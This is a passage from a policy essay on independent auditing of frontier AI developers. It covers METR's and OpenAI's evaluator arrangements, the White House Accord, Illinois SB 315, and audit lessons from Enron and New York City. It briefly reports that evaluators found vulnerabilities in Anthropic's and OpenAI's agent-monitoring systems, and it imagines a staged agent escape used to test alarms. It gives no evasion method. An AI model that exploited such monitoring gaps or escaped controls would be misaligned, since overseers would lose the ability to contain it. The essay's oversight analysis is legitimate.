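In early October, before announcing these terms, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

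OpenAI disputed this account. It said that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing the contracts.

The two accounts overlap, because an employee could have broken the policy by sharing more with an evaluator than OpenAI had approved. The dispute would then be about whether employees shared too much or OpenAI approved too little, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the employees shared.

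The dismissals could discourage other employees either way. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it.

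### Who funds METR, and whom its staff know

METR takes no fee for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore depends on donors, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

With donors paying, a harsh report can't cost METR a fee, but it could still cost METR its access.

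David Sacks and others think the donors also create a conflict of interest. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends indirectly on the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy supports AI safety work. Protos had not verified the claim. Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. According to Forbes, the holding could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation.

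Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, METR's incentive to soften a report is weaker than Accenture's, because METR would have to expect a softer report to raise the value of its donors' shares and the donors to then give it more. Still, a foundation with billions of dollars in one developer isn't an ideal supporter for that developer's evaluator. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of each large donation and whether the donor owns shares in an AI company.

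Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that many METR staff would have to step aside if they followed the rules for financial auditors, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. He also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

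Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but nothing in the announced terms stops it from ending the arrangement. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already at Anthropic. Similar teams at five developers would take 30 staff, and money alone can't quickly produce more people who understand frontier models and have no friends at the companies that build them.

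The evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues list him as a co-author affiliated with AIUC. METR and Transluce are both assessing OpenAI, so anyone hoping that one will catch the other's mistakes has reason to want them to be more independent of each other. Overlaps like this are common in a young field, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that this one affected any finding.

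Goodfire's position is more commercial, since it is using its own interpretability platform at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence or expects to be worth more alone. But a company that might sell itself to OpenAI is a poor choice to judge OpenAI's safety, even if it could be an excellent choice to help fix a training run.

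### Has any finding changed a decision?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have the longest record. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In May 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's first regular Risk Report, in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

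For that review, Anthropic showed METR a draft of its internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR (2026) recommends that readers rely on the original review, in which it judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

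Keeping the original public is good practice because readers can see what Anthropic had to correct. But the May review's visible effect was on a document, and it could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already released the model. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the methodology of a risk report in October but agreed that the risk was low.

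Tests of internal defences have produced more practical results. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that a pilot by METR and Redwood in July and August led OpenAI to fix weaknesses in its monitoring, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes and could publish only a broad summary. Developers have good reason to want fixes like these because they are useful and fairly inexpensive.

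METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up bears on whether the company should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace while METR was gathering its evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company was planning new safety and security steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He didn't say that the company would slow down, or that METR's findings had prompted the new steps.

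McCandlish also admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help competitors accelerate too. Any evaluator faces the second problem, since evidence that a technique is dangerous can also be evidence that it works. Anthropic currently decides for itself whether a redaction serves safety or its business, but an independent body with access to the full report could make that judgment instead.

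### The embedded arrangements under the four tests

No developer is known to have delayed a model or stopped a training run because of an embedded evaluator's findings. But Anthropic gave up its power to block METR's reports, which could cost it money now that it is selling shares to the public. OpenAI gave up less, because it still decides which employees Apollo meets and whether Apollo can use much of what they say.

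METR gained some authority at Anthropic, but only over what people outside the company learn. Neither METR nor OpenAI's four assessors can postpone a launch or require a fix. Much of the evaluators' funding came from donors, so it is weak evidence that the developers have changed their own priorities.

In early December the arrangements were less than two months old, and OpenAI's was already weaker than the pledge it was based on. The end of Apollo's four-month contract will be an early test of whether they last. If Apollo publishes something embarrassing and OpenAI then offers it the broader access both say they hope for, that would be much better evidence of commitment than the announcement was.

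Outsiders have learned things they otherwise wouldn't know, such as how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, but that doesn't measure safety. A better measure would be how many serious problems embedded evaluators find before the developer does, and how long each takes to fix. METR could publish those figures for Anthropic without revealing how any model works.

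## The White House Accord and state laws: audits on a deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated what each evaluator could see. On 29 September 2026, they and four other companies signed a joint commitment with President Trump that included using outside auditors. Illinois had already passed a law requiring audits of the largest developers from 2028. Government backing could give auditors the leverage they have lacked in most AI cases so far, but that depends on who may audit, what criteria they use, and what happens after a bad report.

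### One page and four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Its company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

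Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

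Suppose a developer has an alarm that should sound when an agent in a test reaches the internet. The internal team would check that the alarm reaches somebody who can stop the test. The auditor might stage an escape and find that nobody responded for six hours, and the board committee would then ask managers for a fix. But the Accord sets no maximum response time, and the committee would not have to suspend testing until the fix was made.

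*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that auditors with access to technical information can give better assurance, but that this access also creates a security risk. Using the company's own staff reduces the risk but makes the auditors' independence harder to defend.

The Accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, according to National Law Review. Trump called it "morally binding". The text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test the controls or whether anybody outside the company will see the results. It does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

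Even this was a change for the administration. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Accounting firms and consultancies don't have this political problem, so the Accord may have opened a market that favours them over the specialists who know the models best.

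### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

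*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the deadlines add "heft" to the agreement. Before December, a company could say indefinitely that it was working on an audit, but now journalists can ask on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and which one.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could usefully expose gaps in a draft standard, but it could also end up designing controls that it later assesses, a conflict Desai has warned about. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could test six companies against six different documents.

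Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with a firm that is already looking for the work, but it is a short time to negotiate access to training records or find people who can study them. Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators in place before the December meeting, so they may need to change little. A signatory without evaluators is under more pressure, and its quickest way to meet the deadline would be to buy a narrow review of paperwork.

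The government will soon have to decide what to do next. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February. Officials could know by then which companies had met the deadlines, but hardly anything about the quality of the audits.

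### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Audit firms noticed the gaps in the Accord. In November, Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, called for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors "from being undercut" by those who don't do the work properly.

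They are right about the risk of undercutting. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. If both satisfy the Accord and nobody outside the company can tell them apart, the careful firm has to lower its price, do less work or lose the client. The Gujarat auditors worked in such a market and often reported false readings.

The two firms would also gain from such rules. Schellman is already accredited, so requiring accredited auditors would exclude some competitors while demanding little of Schellman. Proposals that go against an audit firm's interests are therefore easier to trust. Disclosing commercial relationships could embarrass Schellman, which has also certified Anthropic's management system, and outside inspectors could find faults in its work. Desai's list of minimum expectations doesn't include having someone other than the developer choose and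 pay the auditor, a change that would threaten how the whole industry wins business.

Strict qualifications could also keep out good evaluators. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warns that stringent credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators, and suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. Desai doesn't propose restricting audits to licensed accountants, which would exclude METR, whose staff have found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. She accepts that audits need both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

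It would make sense to set qualifications for the whole team, so that an accounting firm and machine-learning researchers could qualify together. Brundage and colleagues also want credible oversight of auditors, but they want the number of auditors to grow rapidly as well. Without that growth, a strict rule with a close deadline would force developers to either break the rule or hire whoever was available.

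### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

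The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must be competent and that its pay can't depend on its findings.

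These rules fill several of the Accord's gaps, but the auditor's main task is narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. Each developer still writes its own framework, so an auditor can report that a company broke its framework but may have little to say if the framework was weak.

Suppose a framework promises that staff will respond to serious alerts within 30 minutes, and the auditor finds that they took longer in 8 of 40 cases. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the report has to explain each deviation. The company could hire more staff, or it could rewrite the framework to promise a "prompt" response, so that the following year's report lists fewer deviations. Because the framework is public, outsiders could at least notice the change.

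The public gets a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days. Two law firms give different accounts of how the state gets the report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says officials receive it on request, while Morrison Foerster says the developer sends them a redacted copy within 30 days. The difference matters because officials who must request a report need the time and a reason to do so.

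The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the government-technology supplier Carahsoft. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is about two days' revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and is trivial for the largest developers. The report may worry them more, since customers, investors and other states' officials could use a finding that a developer broke its own safety rules.

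Developers influenced the audit terms before the bill passed. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets in response to concerns from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic's involvement doesn't show that it weakened the bill, because clearer qualifications make a better law and company secrets need protection. The bill then passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its passage is some evidence that legislatures will sometimes require more than the industry already does, although several developers had begun to work with outside evaluators by then.

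### California and the European Union

Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors more than the developers. The version of SB 813 that legislators first debated in 2025 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself in court if its model injured somebody.

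This gives developers a strong reason to take part. It also gives certifiers a strong reason to be lenient, because developers would look for the easiest route to legal protection. The state's power to remove a certifier would have to outweigh that incentive. An opinion piece in Accounting Today raises a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed verification organisations take payment from the companies they examine. The writer considers the licences a real improvement but wants the organisations to be much more independent.

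The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law required. It would also have let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register lets a state see who is doing the audits and whether the same firm keeps attracting complaints, though it doesn't ensure that auditors are competent.

The EU's Code of Practice includes a duty closer to model testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

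The results of the European evaluation go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The memo *AI Audits* proposes also using that report as the basis for audits under American state laws. Developers would not have to pay several teams to ask similar questions, but any gap in the European evaluation would carry over to every other audit.

| | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
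|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six signatories, by promise | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | The board committee | The committee should make sure managers fix the problem |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | State officials, with a summary for the public | Possible fines if the developer broke the law |
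| California SB 813, 2025 version | Developers that volunteer | Private bodies designated by the state | The certifying body | The developer could lose its certificate and the legal protection |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Nobody, as it regulates auditors | Auditors enrolled with the state | The company under audit | AB 1405 adds no penalty for the company |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators | The AI Office | The company must reassess the risk, and a breach of the AI Act can bring fines |

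The European fines can reach 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, which is 200 times the Illinois maximum for a single violation. Neither law fines a company merely because an outsider found a dangerous capability. This is sensible, because such fines would discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities.

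### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City has already tried a loosely defined audit requirement. Since July 2023, its law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, has required covered employers to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries, and the students found 18.

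The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A job-seeker who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the law, or has ignored the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

An employer whose audit showed bias also had a reason not to publish it. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published audit against the employer, while the fine for a first violation was at most $500. Local Law 144 didn't require the employer to stop using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applied.

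The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that this enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and staff misdirected 75% of them.

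Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Revenue is much harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager, and large developers have to file disclosure statements with the state. They are also few enough that the attorney general could read every audit without waiting for a complaint. The Accord's six signatories are even easier to identify. But the city's experience shows that after the deadline, somebody still has to check whether each audit exists and whether it is any good.

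### What Congress changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after concealing huge debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. If Andersen upset Enron, it risked losing that other work as well as the audit.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of public companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running the internal audit. Independent directors, not the chief executive, now hire the auditor and set its pay. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

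Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board. In the auditor's calculation, the consulting ban reduces *h*, the other business an honest report puts at risk, and inspections raise *d*, the chance that somebody catches a bad audit. Giving the decision to independent directors should reduce *q*, the chance of dismissal for honesty, though the company still pays the auditor.

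Inspection has not made every audit reliable. In 2023 the board's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, but without inspectors nobody would have had a figure. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market in the years around the reform, and that these tended to be the weaker ones. This supports Desai's case for oversight, although AI has far fewer evaluators to lose.

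| Reform after Enron | Its counterpart in the AI rules |
|---|---|
| Limits on consulting for audit clients | Illinois bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and the Accord has no rule |
| Independent directors hire and pay the auditor | The Accord's board committee oversees the auditors, but nothing gives it the sole right to hire them |
| A public body inspects auditors | None in the Accord or Illinois; California's AB 1405 would have added a register and complaints |
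| A levy funds the oversight | Illinois charges large developers fees for administering the act, but each still pays its own auditor |

Accenture has a large business helping clients adopt Claude. If financial auditors' rules applied, it would have a much harder time presenting itself as Anthropic's independent evaluator. The Illinois act has no such consulting rule, so whether Accenture would count as independent may depend on how broadly officials interpret "financial interest".

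Copying all of Sarbanes-Oxley still wouldn't be enough. Enron's auditors already had detailed accounting rules, so Congress could focus on whether auditors applied them honestly. Illinois calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI evaluators have no agreed way to decide, for example, whether a developer has tested hard enough for scheming, so even an honest auditor could lack a firm standard to apply.

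### The Accord and the audit laws under the four tests

By early December, no company was known to have delayed a model or given up a product because of the Accord. Companies of this size can easily afford an auditor. Illinois's law could eventually deter developers from ignoring their own frameworks, since they would have to expect an auditor to record it.

The board committees could significantly shift authority, because a safety team whose warnings reach independent directors can bypass a manager who wants to launch. But the Accord doesn't give the committee or the auditor a veto, and the companies have said only that they aim to hold the first meeting by the end of January.

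It is too early to tell whether the Accord or the Illinois audits will last, because the Accord's first deadline is at the end of December and the audits are more than a year away. A signatory could leave the Accord without penalty. The Illinois requirement is harder to avoid, but a law can remain in force without wide compliance, as Local Law 144 did when many employers published no audit results.

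Nobody can measure results before the first audits. Illinois could prepare by commissioning repeat checks like Gujarat's and publishing how often their findings differed from those of the original audits.
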